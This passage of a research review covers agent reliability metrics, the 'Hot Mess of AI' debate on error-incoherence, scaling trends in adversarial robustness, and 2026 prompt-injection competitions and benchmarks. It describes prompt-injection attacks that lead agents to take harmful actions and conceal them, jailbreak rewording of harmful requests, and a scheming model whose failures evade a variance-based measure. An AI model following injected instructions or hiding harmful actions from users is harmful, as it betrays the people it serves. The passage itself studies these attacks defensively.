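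These differences are tiny, but they can change which token the model picks when two are almost equally likely. The model then generates every later token from different text. When an agent takes dozens of steps, such differences have many chances to arise and grow.

### A score for consistency

Rabanser and colleagues compute an agent's outcome consistency by averaging the single-task score over all $n$ tasks:

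$$C = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(2p_i-1)^2,$$

where $p_i$ is the share of runs in which the agent succeeds on task $i$. Suppose an agent has an 80% chance of success on every task. Its consistency is $(1.6-1)^2 = 0.36$. If its attempts are independent, it has a $1-0.2^5$ = 99.97% chance of succeeding at least once in five runs, but only a $0.8^5$ = 33% chance of succeeding in all five.

An agent with overall accuracy $a$ has a consistency score of at least $(2a-1)^2$. This minimum is 0 at 50% accuracy and approaches 1 as accuracy nears 0% or 100%. A very weak agent must therefore be fairly consistent, because it nearly always fails.

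Using only five runs also makes agents look somewhat more consistent than they are, because so few runs will sometimes agree by luck. The agent with an 80% chance of success would score 0.49 on average instead of 0.36.

The first version of the study used a faulty formula. Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the website that publishes the results, explains that the formula overestimated the variance by a factor of 5/4 when there were five runs. Any task on which the five runs disagreed then got a negative score, which the formula rounded up to 0. *New Paper*, a post by Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan about that first version, reported consistency scores of 30% to 75%. Because of the error, those figures were the share of tasks on which all five runs had the same outcome. That share is meaningful, but it is a much stricter measure, since a task with four successes in five runs scored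 0 and now scores 0.36. With the corrected formula, the 15 agents in the final version score between 0.55 and 0.87.

### Are larger agents more consistent?

Rabanser and colleagues tested models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 tasks that require searching the web, working with files and reasoning in several steps. τ-bench simulates airline customer service, where the agent changes bookings and pays refunds according to a policy. The researchers kept only 26 of its 50 airline tasks because the other 24 contained errors, such as wrong answer keys.

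Each model attempted every task five times. The researchers then repeated the tasks with reworded instructions, with different data formats, and with simulated faults in a fifth of the calls to other software. They also asked each agent to rate its confidence in its result from 0 to 100. Their overall reliability score averages consistency, robustness, and predictability, which measures how well the agent's stated confidence matches its actual success. Consistency covers the agent's outcomes, actions, and use of resources.

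Accuracy climbed steadily over the 24 months of releases, but reliability improved only a little. The reliability gains were moderate on τ-bench and close to zero on GAIA, where GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than the models they replaced. Agents tended to choose the same kinds of action in each run but in a different order. On a scale from 0 to 1, similarity between runs was 0.77 to 0.90 for the mix of actions and 0.58 to 0.78 for their order. Costs also varied a lot between runs, especially on GAIA.

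The developers do not publish the sizes of these models, so "small" here means products designed to be fast and cheap, such as GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku. Calibration, robustness and safety generally improved with size. A well-calibrated agent that reports 80% confidence succeeds 80% of the time, and a safe agent breaks few rules and does little harm when a task goes wrong. However, small models were often as consistent as large ones or more so. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that a larger model can solve a task in more ways, so its runs vary more. They did not test this explanation, and there are at least two others.

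A weak agent can score high on consistency by failing the same tasks every time. Of the 15 agents in Princeton's tracker, the four with accuracy above 74% have outcome consistency scores of 0.81 to 0.87, and ten of the others score between 0.55 and 0.73. The least accurate agent, which succeeds on 16.7% of tasks, scores 0.80, but an agent with that accuracy cannot score below 0.44. The most accurate agent, at 80.0%, scores 0.85 and could have scored as low as 0.36, so it is more stable relative to the minimum its accuracy guarantees. Rabanser and colleagues similarly note that some models are more consistent on GAIA's harder tasks, probably because they fail them every time.

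The other explanation is a difference in settings. The researchers set the temperature to zero for ordinary models, but users cannot change it for reasoning models, so those ran with their developers' defaults. Several of the strongest models are reasoning models, and some of their extra variation may come from random sampling.

Part of the improvement in calibration probably comes from higher accuracy alone. An agent that always reports 100% confidence gets a calibration score equal to its accuracy, so an overconfident agent can improve its score just by succeeding more often, and most agents were badly overconfident on τ-bench. Higher accuracy can't explain the whole gain, because the top-ranked agent has a calibration score of 0.93 with an accuracy of 74.6%. A harder test is whether an agent is more confident on the tasks it gets right than on those it gets wrong. On that measure, newer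 models improved on τ-bench but stayed level or got worse on GAIA.

Consistency can differ more between tasks than between models. Princeton's *Agent* page for GPT-5.5 lists an overall consistency of 0.61 on one benchmark and 0.84 on the other. That gap is wider than the gap between the most and least consistent of the 15 agents when each agent's scores are averaged over both benchmarks.

A reviewer on PREreview, a website for public reviews of preprints, praised the study but questioned how it combines its measures. Equal weights may not suit every use, and if consistent models also tend to be well calibrated, the overall score counts the same quality twice. The reviewer also doubted whether a model's stated confidence is a good basis for judging predictability, and whether another AI model can reliably judge how harmful a failure was. These objections matter most for the overall score and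 for safety, and hardly affect outcome consistency, which depends only on whether each run succeeded.

### Could accuracy make consistency irrelevant?

A perfectly accurate model is always consistent, and a highly accurate one must be nearly so. An agent with 99% accuracy, for example, has a consistency of at least 0.96, no matter how its failures are distributed. Variation between runs is therefore a minor concern for narrow jobs that a model already does almost without error.

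In their post, Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that reliability may matter less than they think if accuracy gets high enough. If an agent succeeds 99% of the time, they write, people may be able to tolerate the remaining 1% even if it is completely unpredictable. But they argue that high-stakes unsupervised work needs an accuracy of 99.9% to 99.999%, and they doubt that agents built on language models are on track to reach it.

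They also concede that reliability is not necessarily improving slowly just because it is improving more slowly than accuracy. If the trend in the first version of the study continued in a straight line, agents would be fully reliable in about three years. They expect slower progress than that, because they think going from 90% to 99% reliability is about as hard as going from 99% to 99.9%. Both forecasts are weakly supported, since they extend a short and noisy trend.

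For the tasks in the study, consistency still matters separately from accuracy, because the best agent's 80% success rate is compatible with any consistency score from 0.36 to 1. The newest model tested dates from May 2026, and later models may be closer to being so accurate that consistency no longer needs separate attention.

### Separating constant errors from varying ones

Outcome consistency doesn't distinguish between a model that gives the same wrong answer each time and one that gives a different wrong answer each time. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) separates these cases by splitting a model's error into bias, the part that stays the same across runs, and variance, the part that changes.

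For a multiple-choice question, let $y$ be a list with a 1 for the right option and 0 for the others. Let $f$ be the model's answer in one run, written in the same way, and let $\bar f$ be the average of its answers over many runs. Then

$$\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert y-f\rVert^2}_{\text{error}} = \underbrace{\lVert y-\bar f\rVert^2}_{\text{bias}^2} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \bar f-f\rVert^2}_{\text{variance}},$$

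where $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the average over runs and $\lVert\cdot\rVert^2$ for the sum of squared differences. Error-incoherence is the total variance over all questions divided by the total error. It is 0 if the model never departs from its usual answers, and 1 if its answers are right on average and all of the error comes from variation.

Suppose a question has four options. A small model chooses the right one 30% of the time and otherwise always chooses the same wrong one. A larger model is right 70% of the time and chooses each of the three wrong options 10% of the time. If each answer is written as a 1 for the chosen option and 0s for the others, a wrong answer differs from the right one in two places, so its squared error is 2. The average error is then $0.7\times2=1.4$ for the small model and $0.3\times2=0.6$ for the larger one. With the right option listed first, the small model's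 average answer is (0.3, 0.7, 0, 0), which gives a squared bias of $0.7^2+0.7^2=0.98$. The larger model's is (0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1), which gives $0.3^2+3\times0.1^2=0.12$. The rest of each error is variance, which is 0.42 for the small model and 0.48 for the larger one.

| | Small model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 30% | 70% |
| Squared error | 1.40 | 0.60 |
| Squared bias | 0.98 | 0.12 |
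| Variance | 0.42 | 0.48 |
| Error-incoherence | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| Outcome consistency | 0.16 | 0.16 |

The larger model has less than half the error of the smaller one, but its error-incoherence is far higher because bias fell while variance rose slightly. Error-incoherence can rise even when variance falls, as long as bias falls faster. The two models have the same outcome consistency because their success rates, 30% and 70%, are equally far from 50%. Two studies of the same pair of models could therefore reach different conclusions about whether size affects stability.

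Most of the rise in error-incoherence in this example comes from the higher accuracy. If the larger model always made the same mistake when it was wrong, its error-incoherence would still be 0.7, because on a single question with only one wrong answer, this measure equals the model's accuracy. Error-incoherence can therefore rise with size even if the wrong answers have not become more varied.

### How the mix of errors changes with size

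Hägele and colleagues applied this method to Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion parameters, using 5,700 questions from MMLU. Each model answered every question three times with each of ten random sets of solved examples in the prompt, for a total of 30 answers, so the variance includes some sensitivity to the prompt as well as variation between identical runs. The main results use a version of the split based on logarithms of probabilities, but squared error gave similar patterns.

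The researchers grouped the questions by how long the 32B model reasoned about them. Accuracy fell as this reasoning grew longer, so its length is a reasonable guide to difficulty. Larger models had lower error in every group. On easy questions their error-incoherence also fell, so a larger share of the remaining error came from mistakes they repeated each time. On the hardest questions error-incoherence stayed flat or rose, although the trend was noisy. Bias fell with size at a similar rate in all the groups, but variance fell much more slowly on the hard questions.

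Qwen3 showed the same pattern on GPQA. Hägele and colleagues also tested Gemma 3 and Llama 3. Error-incoherence on the hardest questions again tended to rise with model size, except for Llama 3 on MMLU.

The method may partly explain this pattern. The calculation assumes that every official answer is correct. If some are wrong, a strong model's correct answers to those questions will be marked wrong every time, making its errors on easy questions look more constant than they are. And because the groups were based on the 32B model's reasoning, the hardest group may contain questions on which that model in particular was unsure. This second effect is probably small, since the lengths of different models' reasoning were correlated.

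The paper's summary emphasised that larger models were more incoherent "in several settings", which drew criticism. RobertM, in *Anthropic's “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, argued that in most of the experiments larger models were at least as coherent as smaller ones. For Gemma 3, error-incoherence fell with size in four of the five groups of questions and rose slightly in the hardest group. He thought the increases for Qwen3 looked like noise.

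Sohl-Dickstein, a co-author of the paper, replied that the answer depends on how one weighs the experiments, since two of the three main settings show a clear increase and only the language models show mixed results. But the two settings with a clear increase are weak evidence about run-to-run stability.

One of them is a survey of 15 people. Four of them drew up lists of 60 AI models, organisms, well-known people and institutions. Five others ranked the entries by intelligence, and the remaining six ranked them by coherence, meaning how well their behaviour fits a single consistent set of goals. The entries ranked as more intelligent were generally those ranked as less coherent. These rankings reflect people's impressions, and they concern consistency of goals rather than whether a model gives the same answer each time.

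The other setting is an artificial task. Hägele and colleagues trained small networks, with about 47,000 to 5 million parameters, to imitate an optimiser, a procedure that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. The function was

$$g(x)=\tfrac{1}{2}(x-b)^{T}A(x-b),$$

where $x$ is a position described by four numbers, $b$ is the lowest point, and $A$ makes the surface much steeper in some directions than in others. The networks learned from 20,000 example paths to predict the next step from the current position. In the test, each network followed its own predictions for 2,048 steps from each of 4,096 starting points.

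Larger networks ended up closer to the lowest point. As size increased, bias fell much faster than variance, so error-incoherence rose. Hägele and colleagues conclude that the networks learned the right target sooner than they learned to pursue it reliably over many steps. However, the networks ran at temperature zero and the variance is between paths from different starting points, so the result doesn't show that a larger network would vary more if run repeatedly from the same starting point.

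Both sides can accept the weaker claim that making a language model larger does not consistently reduce the share of its error that comes from variation. Hägele and colleagues revised their blog post after the criticism and now describe the relationship between intelligence and error-incoherence as inconsistent.

### Longer reasoning and averaged answers

The link with reasoning length is much firmer. Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and Qwen3 on science questions, programming tasks and questions about safety-related behaviour. The longer a model reasoned or the more actions it took, the larger the share of its error that came from variance. For Qwen3 on GPQA, this relationship was nearly identical at every size, even though the larger models were more accurate.

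Harder questions lead to longer reasoning, so difficulty could explain the result. To check, the researchers split the answers to each question at the median length. The longer half had clearly higher error-incoherence, with little difference in accuracy. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* offers a different explanation. A short argument may plausibly lead to only one or two of the options, while a longer one can be made to support more. The extra variation would then come from the questions, regardless of which model answered them.

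Controlling how much a model reasons gives better evidence about cause than observing how its reasoning length varies naturally. When Hägele and colleagues gave models larger reasoning budgets, accuracy rose and error-incoherence fell slightly for every model except Claude Sonnet 4. Unusually long reasoning therefore seems to be mainly a sign that a model is unsure, and more inference compute does not in itself make answers less stable. Similarly, Gema and colleagues found that DeepSeek R1's accuracy dropped when its answers happened to run long, but not when the researchers controlled the length.

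Inference compute can also reduce variation directly when it is used to generate several answers and average them. Hägele and colleagues collected 320 answers from o4-mini to each GPQA question and averaged them in groups of up to 32. As theory predicts, variance was inversely proportional to group size, while bias stayed the same.

In the four-option example, averaging four answers cuts the larger model's variance from 0.48 to 0.12 and its total error from 0.60 to 0.24. The small model's error falls only from 1.40 to about 1.09, because most of it is bias. A majority vote over many answers would nearly always be right for the larger model and wrong for the small one. Higher error-incoherence can therefore be an advantage, because repetition can remove more of the error. This helps agents less, because an agent usually can't send a payment or delete a file several times and average the results.

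### What "incoherent" errors imply

Hägele and colleagues asked how very capable AI systems will fail. They associate bias with consistently pursuing a wrong goal, and variance with failures more like industrial accidents. Because errors on long tasks are mostly variance, they expect accidents to be more likely than the pursuit of a wrong goal, unless developers train a system towards one.

RobertM objected that this conclusion relies on the everyday meaning of "incoherent". A model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 counts as almost entirely incoherent, although it rarely makes mistakes and could be very good at pursuing goals. Someone replying on the paper's behalf agreed that the word had caused confusion, suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name, and accepted that some of the writing overstated the implications for superintelligence. The abstract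 of the conference version of *The Hot Mess of AI* uses "incoherence", but the term has since been changed to "error-incoherence".

Sohl-Dickstein defended the main argument, replying that if a model's rare errors differ from run to run, any wrong goal it pursues will not persist from one run to the next, which is safer. He also rejected the charge that the paper ignores models that scheme against their users, arguing that such a model would consistently bring about the same unwanted outcome, so its failures would appear as bias.

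That holds only if the model misbehaves in most runs. If it does what the user wants nine times out of ten and takes the same harmful action the tenth time, its squared error is 0.2 and its squared bias is only 0.02. Its error-incoherence is therefore 0.9, even though all its failures are identical. A more direct check is how often two wrong answers to the same question agree. For this model they always agree, while for the larger model in the four-option example they agree a third of the time.

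## Does scale protect models against deliberate attacks?

Larger language models are much harder to attack on some tasks but no harder on others. Training a model on attacks protects it more dependably than making it larger. Larger models need fewer attack examples for this training, but the training takes more compute.

A model can cope with most random changes and still fail on inputs picked out by a search, as Mondorf and colleagues found with school problems. In most of the studies here, the attack is an automated search for text that changes the model's output when added to the input. The attack success rate is the share of inputs that the model handles correctly before the attack and wrongly after it, so it excludes mistakes the model already made without the attack.

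### Earlier work on image models

Researchers first studied such attacks on image classifiers, which can mislabel a picture after changes too small for a person to notice. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2025) reviews this work. Deeper networks, wider networks and more unlabelled training images all improved robustness, which is consistent with a theorem linking a network's size to how smoothly it can fit its data. But the researchers who measured scaling most directly concluded that scale alone would not solve the problem.

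*Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025) describes one of the largest attempts to protect a model against deliberate attacks. The developers used adversarial training, which means further training on attacked inputs labelled with the right answers. Their model had about 1 billion parameters, and they used about 5 billion examples. It classified 83.9% of ordinary ImageNet pictures correctly, and 71% when an attacker could change each pixel's brightness by up to 4 steps out of 255. The 71% was more than 10 percentage points better than earlier work, but the attack still nearly doubled the error rate.

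### Size without safety training

Howe and colleagues ran the broadest public study of how scale affects language models' robustness to attacks. They trained Pythia and Qwen2.5 models, with 7.6 million to 14 billion parameters, on six tasks with two possible answers each. The models had to decide whether an email is spam, whether a film review is positive, which of two chatbot conversations is more helpful, which is more harmless, whether two passwords match, and which of two words is longer. Only the Pythia models did the last two tasks. A seventh task tested whether Qwen2.5 chat models refuse harmful requests.

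On film reviews, the strongest search succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. But on spam, a Pythia model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to attack than one with 124 million. Larger models were no more robust on the word-length task, even though accuracy on unattacked questions rose from 88% for the smallest model to 96% for the largest. In the Qwen2.5 family, larger models were somewhat more robust on film reviews and harmlessness but not on spam.

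The pattern was more consistent among the chat models, where larger ones were harder to push into answering harmful requests. But Howe and colleagues think this is because the larger models learned more from their earlier safety training. The smaller models were also poor at refusing to begin with. Before any attack, only models with 3 billion parameters or more refused over 90% of the requests.

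Other evidence on jailbreaks (attempts to get forbidden help from a model) is also mixed. Howe and colleagues cite a study by Ganguli and others in which people generally found larger models harder to break, though it covered only three sizes. Zaremba and colleagues cite a study by Ren and others in which models with more pretraining compute were less robust.

### How much effort the attacker makes

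An attack success rate means little without the effort behind it. Howe and colleagues found that success rises smoothly with the compute an attacker spends. If $\rho$ is the success rate and $\kappa$ is the attacker's compute, the relationship is roughly

$$\log_{10}\frac{\rho}{1-\rho} = a\log_{10}\kappa + b,$$

where a smaller $a$ means that the attacker gains less from extra compute. With $a = 1$, for instance, ten times the compute raises a 1% success rate to about 9%, and another factor of ten raises it to about 50%. Larger models often had a smaller $a$, but there were exceptions, including one of the searches on spam.

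Weak tests can therefore make a defence look much better than it is. Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, attacked a search model that they had trained to resist crude edits to text. Attacks that used a modest search succeeded in 9% of cases, compared with 72% against the version without this training. Attacks that used a larger search succeeded against the trained model in 78% of cases.

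### Adversarial training

Howe and colleagues trained their binary classifiers to resist attacks over a series of rounds. In each round, they attacked part of the training data, added 200 new attacked examples to a pool, and trained the model on 1,000 examples drawn from the pool and the original data. They strengthened the search for attacks from round to round because a fixed search soon stopped finding any that worked.

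On several tasks, five rounds cut the attack success rate from above 90% to below 20%. Further rounds cut it to below 5% for models of all sizes, and accuracy on ordinary inputs usually stayed the same or improved.

Larger models needed fewer rounds of adversarial training, and so fewer adversarial examples, to reach a given level of robustness. They still used more compute overall, because finding attacks and training on them both require running the larger network many times. Large models that started out more robust kept their lead, but small models improved at a similar rate, so training didn't widen the gap.

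### The balance of attack and defence

If both sides can buy more robustness or more successful attacks with compute, it matters whose money goes further. Howe and colleagues plotted the compute $A$ that an attacker needs for a 2% success rate against the compute $D$ that the defender has spent on adversarial training. Both axes are logarithmic, so a straight line with slope $s$ means

$$\log A = s\log D + c, \qquad\text{or}\qquad A \propto D^{s}.$$

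With a slope of 1, an attacker has to double their compute whenever the defender does to keep a 2% success rate. If the slope is 0.5, doubling $D$ multiplies $A$ by only $2^{0.5}$, or about 1.41, so the attacker needs 1.41 times as much compute to get back to 2%. To make attacks require ten times as much compute, the defender would have to use a hundred times as much.

The slope was below 1 at every model size in the study. If both sides doubled their compute, attacks would succeed more often, so in this sense attackers had the advantage. The slope doesn't show whether attack or defence takes more compute in total, because a developer runs adversarial training once to protect every later use of the model, while $A$ is the compute used to attack a single input.

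The attackers' advantage shrank as models grew. The lines for larger models lie higher on the plot, so an attacker needs more compute against the same amount of defence compute. When compute is counted in raw operations, part of this shift occurs simply because each attack step takes more operations on a larger model. Suppose a model is 100 times larger but takes the same number of attack steps and training rounds. Attack and defence compute both rise 100-fold, and with a slope of 0.5 the line moves up by a factor of $100/100^{0.5} = 10$, although the model is no harder to fool.

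To allow for this, Howe and colleagues also measured the attacker's and defender's compute as fractions of each model's pretraining compute. In the two cases they show, spam for Pythia and harmlessness for Qwen2.5, each model's adversarial training used 0.001% of its pretraining compute. Larger models were still harder to attack when the attacker used the same fraction of pretraining compute, so the shift probably reflects some real gain in robustness.

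If these trends continue, attacking a sufficiently large model would eventually take more compute than defending it. Howe and colleagues present this as a possibility, but the crossover lies beyond every model they tested. Their evidence on the balance between attack and defense comes from tasks with two possible answers, which are much simpler than the work of a chatbot or an agent. The slope was also worse for the defender when the attack differed from the one used in training, and a better search method could reduce the compute needed to attack every model in the plot. On the other hand, developers can generate attacked examples with less compute and add separate filters, neither of which the study included.

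### Attacks that differ from the training

Developers rarely know in advance which attacks their models will face. In Howe and colleagues' experiments, training against the strongest search also protected models against a weaker one, about equally well at every size. Size mattered more when the researchers trained Pythia models with the added text at the end of the input and then tested them with it elsewhere. Large models kept most of their protection when the text appeared nine tenths of the way through, while small ones improved more slowly or stopped improving. No model was reliably protected when the text appeared at the beginning.

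Tamber and colleagues found an attack that worked better on larger models. They studied reward models, which score another language model's answers during its training. A reward model's mistakes matter because the model being trained learns to produce whatever scores well, including bad answers that the reward model overrates. They tested three published reward models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters, none of which had received adversarial training as far as the researchers knew.

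| Attack | 1B | 3B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insert an unrelated sentence into a good answer | 0.46% | 0.56% | 2.01% |
| Make crude edits to a bad answer | 86.0% | 57.3% | 84.0% |
| Swap tokens, guided by the model's internal calculations | 86.3% | 68.3% | 88.0% |
| Swap words for plausible alternatives | 95.0% | 89.7% | 93.7% |

The first attack, inserting an unrelated sentence, counted as a success if it raised the answer's score at all. The other three counted as successes if the bad answer scored higher than the good one. The first attack succeeded about four times as often on the largest model as on the smallest. The middle-sized model was the most robust to the other three, so robustness to them didn't steadily rise or fall with size. Three models and 100 prompts are too few to establish that size makes reward models weaker, but the results are evidence against the idea that size reliably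 makes them stronger.

Targeted training had a much larger effect. In a separate 3-billion-parameter reward model, it cut the success rate of inserted sentences from 2.33% to 0.03%. But the protection was often narrow. When a search model was trained against crude edits, the success rate of inserted sentences rose slightly, from 21.1% to 23.0%. Combining several kinds of adversarial training usually gave the broadest protection.

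### Longer reasoning as a defence

Zaremba and colleagues at OpenAI tested whether inference compute could protect models that had not been trained against the attacks. They gave o1-preview and o1-mini mathematics problems along with a passage that the models were told to ignore. An attacker controlled the passage and used it to try to make the models give a particular wrong answer. For a fixed amount of attacker effort, the attacks' success rate usually fell towards zero as the models reasoned for longer. Longer reasoning also helped models resist hostile instructions in a web page they were using to answer a question.

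Forty people also attacked o1-preview without knowing how much reasoning it was using. They needed an average of 11.0 attempts per success at the lowest of five reasoning levels and 22.6 at the highest. The average was about 16 at each of the three levels in between. Each average is based on only 20 successful attacks.

More reasoning gave little protection when the rule was unclear. If a request for harmful information failed, the attacker could ask for something similar, without the obvious bad intent, that the rules didn't clearly forbid. Zaremba and colleagues argue that many of these successes reflect a mismatch between the grader and the model's policy, because a model that gives general information may be following its rules. They also found a prompt that made o1-mini reason less, which left it more vulnerable, but o1-preview resisted this prompt much better.

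Altered images were another weak point. McDonald, Lei and colleagues (2025) note in *Get RICH or Die Scaling* that OpenAI's model still misclassified 39% of attacked images at the highest level of reasoning, down from 46% at first. They propose that reasoning can enforce a rule only if the model can still make sense of the attacked input, which depends on its training.

Researchers compared versions of the vision-language model LLaVA with different amounts of adversarial training. The attacker altered a picture to make the model produce a chosen sentence, and the researchers added an instruction to ignore any text in the picture. They measured the attacker's loss, which is higher when the chosen sentence is less likely. After 300 attack steps, the loss for the version with the most adversarial training was 21.1 with the instruction and 12.4 without it. The instruction made almost no difference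 in the version with a moderate amount of training, and it failed to stop the attack in the version with none.

Training mattered in the same way for a 20-billion-parameter reasoning model. Longer reasoning barely protected it until McDonald and colleagues trained its vision network to resist attacks. They tested models with up to 90 billion parameters and report that size doesn't explain their results.

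Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, repeated the test on 12 public reasoning models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, raising the limit on reasoning from 100 to 16,000 tokens. At the higher limit, QwQ, a 32-billion-parameter model, ignored about 75% of the hostile instructions in its input, up from 35%. It also avoided revealing a secret contained in its prompt in about 80% of cases, up from 60%. As in OpenAI's study, longer reasoning made little difference to how often models refused harmful requests.

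The benefit reversed when Wu and colleagues checked the reasoning itself for harmful or secret content. If each new token has at least a probability $p$ of revealing such content, the probability that it appears somewhere in $L$ tokens is at least

$$1-(1-p)^L.$$

With $p = 0.0001$, this is about 1% for 100 tokens and 80% for 16,000. In one 14-billion-parameter model, the share of cases in which the reasoning stayed clean fell from about 90% to under 20%. How much this matters depends on the attack. A secret has leaked as soon as an attacker can read it, but a hostile instruction that appears only in the reasoning does no harm unless something acts on it, which can happen when an agent uses tools while it reasons.

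### Prompt injection in 2026

The most pressing attack on agents is prompt injection, in which someone hides hostile instructions in material the model reads, such as an email or a web page. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition run by the security company Gray Swan, in which 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent took a harmful action and its reply to the user concealed this.

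Attacks sometimes succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants could see the whole conversation and knew which action to aim for, so a real attacker would usually have a harder task. But the rates also include many clumsy attempts, which lower them. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, a single attempt against Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time in a Gray Swan benchmark of very strong attacks. The success rate rose to 33.6% with ten attempts and 63% with a hundred.

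If every attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of success, a hundred attempts would succeed at least once more than 99% of the time. The actual figure is lower, which suggests that the model resists some attacks almost every time and is much weaker against others. The single-attempt rate still understates the risk from an attacker who can keep trying.

A model's resistance to attack also depends on the setting. VentureBeat reported in February 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attack attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the same model operated a computer through its graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and at least one of 200 succeeded 78.6% of the time. With extra safeguards, the rate for 200 attempts was still 57.1%.

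Newer models have done considerably better. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* describes results that Anthropic published in July 2026. On a Gray Swan test with 15 attempts per scenario, the attack success rate fell from 5.5% for Opus 4.8 to 2.0% for Opus 5. Attacks on Opus 5 as a browser agent failed in all 129 test scenarios. Even if those scenarios were a random sample of real attacks, the true success rate could still be about 2%. Attackers will also look for weaknesses that the test didn't cover. In December 2025, OpenAI had said that prompt injection might never be fully solved.

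Fixed tests become outdated as attackers learn, so Gray Swan keeps running the competition. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists rounds in April, June, July and August 2026, and describes a new three-week contest with large prizes for attacks on the versions of agents that customers use.

### Do the gains come from size or from targeted training?

Within the Claude 4.5 family, the more capable models resisted prompt injection better. Attacks in the competition succeeded 0.5% of the time against Opus, 1.0% against Sonnet and 1.3% against Haiku. Haiku is the small, fast model, so this is some evidence that size helps.

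The differences between developers were much larger. Across all 13 models, attack success correlated only weakly with scores on GPQA, the graduate-level science test ($r = -0.31$), and with so few models this could easily be chance. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both scored about 85% on GPQA, but attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time against Gemini 2.5 Pro and 4.8% against Kimi K2. Dziemian and colleagues conclude that a model's family and training matter more than its capability.

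They also reran 2,679 successful attacks from the competition on every model. These attacks worked 53% of the time on Qwen3 VL, which has 235 billion parameters, and 2.5% of the time on Opus 4.5. The comparison favours Opus 4.5, because only 44 of the attacks had originally succeeded against it, but that can't account for a gap this wide. Those 44 attacks worked on each of the other models 44% to 81% of the time.

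A small model also resisted attacks well in *INFUSE* (2026), a newer benchmark covering 19 models. Injections succeeded 8.4% of the time against Claude Haiku 4.5, compared with 19.6% on average, but 41.9% of the time against Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, another small, fast model. Haiku was still less useful under attack, completing 52.6% of its tasks compared with 75.0% without an attack.

OpenAI has described its targeted training in the most detail. In *GPT-Red*, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) trained one model to write injections and others to resist them. The attacker earned a reward when an injection worked, and the defenders earned one for resisting it and finishing their original task. As the defenders improved, the attacker had to find new weaknesses, which gave the defenders harder examples to learn from. This adversarial training used about as much compute as some of OpenAI's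 largest reinforcement learning runs.

The resulting attacker found working injections against every earlier model in the GPT-5 series and succeeded in more of the competition's scenarios than people had. OpenAI used the attacker to train GPT-5.6. Wallace and colleagues call GPT-5.6 the company's most robust model against injection, but they say robustness is still far from solved. GPT-5.6 also differs from its predecessors in other ways, so its improvement can't all be credited to this training.

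Results for Anthropic's recent models are similar. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Sonnet 5 resisted injection better than Sonnet 4.6, which is in the same product tier. In the same month, Anthropic found that Mythos 5, which is in a higher tier than Opus, was broadly level with Opus 4.8 under attacks on agents in general, but had the best result so far on a Gray Swan injection benchmark.

The next version, Mythos 5.1, also improved unevenly. It became more robust to prompt injection, according to the commentary *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, but Anthropic found that it gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models. If greater capability were the main protection, resistance to both should have improved together. The difference is easier to explain if resistance to each kind of attack depends largely on training specific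 to it.

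## What do scores on causal questions show about larger models?

Larger models usually score higher on causal questions, especially questions about what would happen if something changed. But a high score is weak evidence of causal understanding, because a model can often answer from remembered facts or from patterns in the wording of the test. Randomly generated problems give better evidence, and larger models reason more accurately on those too.

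### Observing, intervening and imagining otherwise

An example shows how Pearl's three levels differ. Suppose half of the patients with a disease have a mild form and half have a severe form. Doctors give a drug mostly to the severe cases, and the drug raises the recovery rate by 10 percentage points in both groups.

| | Share given the drug | Recovery with the drug | Recovery without it |
|---|---|---|---|
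| Mild | 20% | 90% | 80% |
| Severe | 80% | 50% | 40% |

Questions at the first level are about observation, such as how often patients who take the drug recover. Of these patients, 20% have mild cases and 80% severe ones, so their recovery rate is $0.2\times90+0.8\times50=58\%$. Among patients who don't take it, the proportions are reversed, and the rate is $0.8\times80+0.2\times40=72\%$. Someone who saw only these two figures might conclude that the drug is harmful.

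The second level, intervention, concerns what would happen if doctors gave the drug to everyone. Half of the people taking it would then be mild cases, so 70% would recover. If doctors gave it to nobody, 60% would. With $X$ for taking the drug, $Y$ for recovery and $z$ for the two degrees of severity, the observed and interventional rates are

$$P(Y\mid X)=\sum_z P(Y\mid X,z)\,P(z\mid X), \qquad P(Y\mid do(X))=\sum_z P(Y\mid X,z)\,P(z),$$

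where $do(X)$ stands for an intervention on $X$. The two formulas differ only in how they weight the mild and severe groups. The second one is correct here because severity is the only thing that affects both who gets the drug and who recovers. The recovery figures can't confirm that assumption, so the calculation needs a causal model as well as data.

The third level is about what would have happened otherwise. Suppose a severe patient took the drug and recovered. Would she have recovered without it? If the drug never prevents a recovery, the 40% of severe patients who would recover without it are all among the 50% who recover with it, so the probability that she would have recovered anyway is 40/50, or 80%. But the drug might instead cure 50% who would have stayed ill and prevent recovery in the 40% who would have got better on their own, in which case the probability is zero. Both possibilities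 fit the same recovery rates, so even a perfect experiment on groups of patients can't be used to tell which is true.

### Reasoning or repetition?

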